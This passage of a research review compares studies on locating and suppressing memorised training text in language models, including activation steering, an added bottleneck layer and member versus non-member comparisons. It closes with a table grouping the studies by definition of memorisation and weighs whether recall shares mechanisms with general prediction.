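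They used the signal to find a pattern of activity that accompanies high-scoring tokens. When this pattern appears while the model generates text, their method shifts the activations in one layer to make recitation less likely. The share of test passages that Pythia 6.9B reproduced fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on personal records. The method reduced exact reproduction from 77% to 1% when each record appeared three times in the training data, but only from 100% to 84% when it appeared eight times.

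*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) added a layer just before the output of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to compress the models' final activations. This substantially reduced the probability of extracting passages from four books. Neither this study nor the previous one changed the model's original weights, so the drop in extraction cannot mean that the weights no longer hold the text.

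### Comparing members with non-members

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, grouped texts by membership, meaning whether the model had trained on them, regardless of whether it could recite them. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B on a random selection of competition mathematics problems and compared those problems with the ones they left out.

The study measured two quantities at each layer. Decodable information is how well a simple predictor, trained on the layer's activations, can identify the next token of the true solution. Used information is how well the model's own output stage identifies that token from the same activations. The study then compared training-set members with non-members using difference-in-differences.

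With ordinary fine-tuning, used and decodable information both improved more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with the number of epochs. Dai and colleagues also studied methods that reveal membership by rewarding a model for reconstructing candidate texts. These methods generally reduced used information, but less for members. With one of them, the difference at the final layer was 0.18 nats on one set of problems and 0.20 on another. There was no comparable difference in decodable information. By swapping activations between models, they traced the effect to the middle layers.

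A model's behaviour on members can therefore change relative to non-members without a matching change in the information that a simple predictor can decode from its internals, so changes in extraction rates after further training may not reflect changes in how much the model has stored. Because the researchers chose the members at random, comparing members with non-members shows the average effect of training on these problems, but not whether the model memorised any particular one. The decodable information may also include general mathematical skill.

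### The studies by definition

The table groups the studies by how the researchers decided that a text was memorised. Chang and colleagues appear twice because they ran two kinds of test.

| How texts were chosen | Study | Comparison | Intervention | What success can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction | Stoehr and colleagues | Training paragraphs the model could not continue | Adjusting 0.1% of the weights | Recitation depends on these weights |
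| Near-exact extraction | Chang and colleagues | Other memorised sequences and random text | Disabling neurons | These neurons matter more to one sequence than to others |
| Exact extraction | Merullo and colleagues | Ordinary text and other tasks | Removing low-curvature components | Recitation needs narrowly used components |
| Extraction | *Guess or Recall?* | Passages the model could not reproduce | None | Attention differs between kinds of passage |
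| Extraction, with a reference model to find positions | Zhang, Shang and Li | Positions with a low signal and ordinary text | Shifting activations | The model can be steered away from reciting |
| Probability of extraction | El Zein and colleagues | Other tasks | Adding a layer | A filter can make recitation less likely |
| Planting in chosen weights | Chang and colleagues | The model before planting | None: locating the chosen weights | The method can find compactly stored text |
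| Planting during ordinary training | Huang and colleagues | A control model without the text | Swapping activations | Which components carry what the model learned from the text |
| Planned repetition | Ghosal and colleagues | Unseen stories | Removing reserved neurons | Training can isolate some of what repetition adds |
| Membership | Dai and colleagues | Non-members | Further training and swapping activations | The average effect of training on a group of texts |

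Six of these nine studies used extraction to choose texts or to judge success, so the components they found may help produce frequent or predictable text in general rather than single training examples. For example, Huang and colleagues found that, in a sample of sequences that Pythia 6.9B could recite, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They inspected the rest by hand and classed 54% of these as templates, 21% as variants of other texts, 17% as patterns such as number sequences, and 8% as combinations of common phrases. None was a convincing case of the model memorising a text it had seen only once.

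None of the nine studies ranked ordinary training texts by counterfactual memorisation before looking inside the model. Huang and colleagues came closest by discarding tokens that a control model could predict, but they planted the passages in the training data and compared only one pair of models at a time. Outside language modelling, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) links a related kind of curvature to the effect of leaving an image out of training, but does not establish whether curvature is the main contribution to that effect.

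If researchers chose texts by counterfactual score, they would study fewer template pages and more unusual documents and reports of single events. A model may be unable to recite many of these in full, so researchers would need to measure how an ablation changes the probability of each token.

### Two readings of the evidence

These results may mean that parts of memorisation can be separated from the rest of the network. Small sets of weights and neurons affect recitation much more than random sets of the same size. The edit by Merullo and colleagues left logical reasoning working and also suppressed quotations that they had not used to tune it, which suggests that different memorised passages depend on similar kinds of components. Ghosal and colleagues showed that random strings can be removed from an ordinary model with little damage, and that a suitable training procedure makes natural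 text easier to remove too.

The other interpretation is that recalling memorised text uses the same mechanisms as general prediction. Huang and colleagues found that a control model's weights could perform much of the computation that produces memorised tokens. In the ablation experiments, neurons that mattered to one passage often mattered to similar passages. Merullo and colleagues could not suppress recitation without also harming arithmetic and factual recall. The interventions on standard pretrained models also made them worse at predicting ordinary text, sometimes considerably.

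The choice of texts can make memorisation look more or less separate from general prediction than it is. Comparing recited text with text the model predicts badly makes it look more separate, because any component that helps with predictable text will appear to be specific to memorisation. But recited passages contain many tokens that the model could have predicted anyway, which makes recall look more dependent on general mechanisms. Huang and colleagues removed this second bias by excluding tokens the control could predict, and still found that recall and general prediction share mechanisms extensively. This is the strongest evidence for shared mechanisms, although it comes from a model with only 160 million parameters.

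The two readings are compatible if they describe different parts of the process. A model may store the distinctive details of a passage in a fairly small set of weights and use its general knowledge of language to produce the surrounding words. Disabling either would then stop the recitation. A researcher could distinguish the two effects by measuring the damage separately for names and numbers that only the passage supplies and for phrases that an OUT model also predicts.
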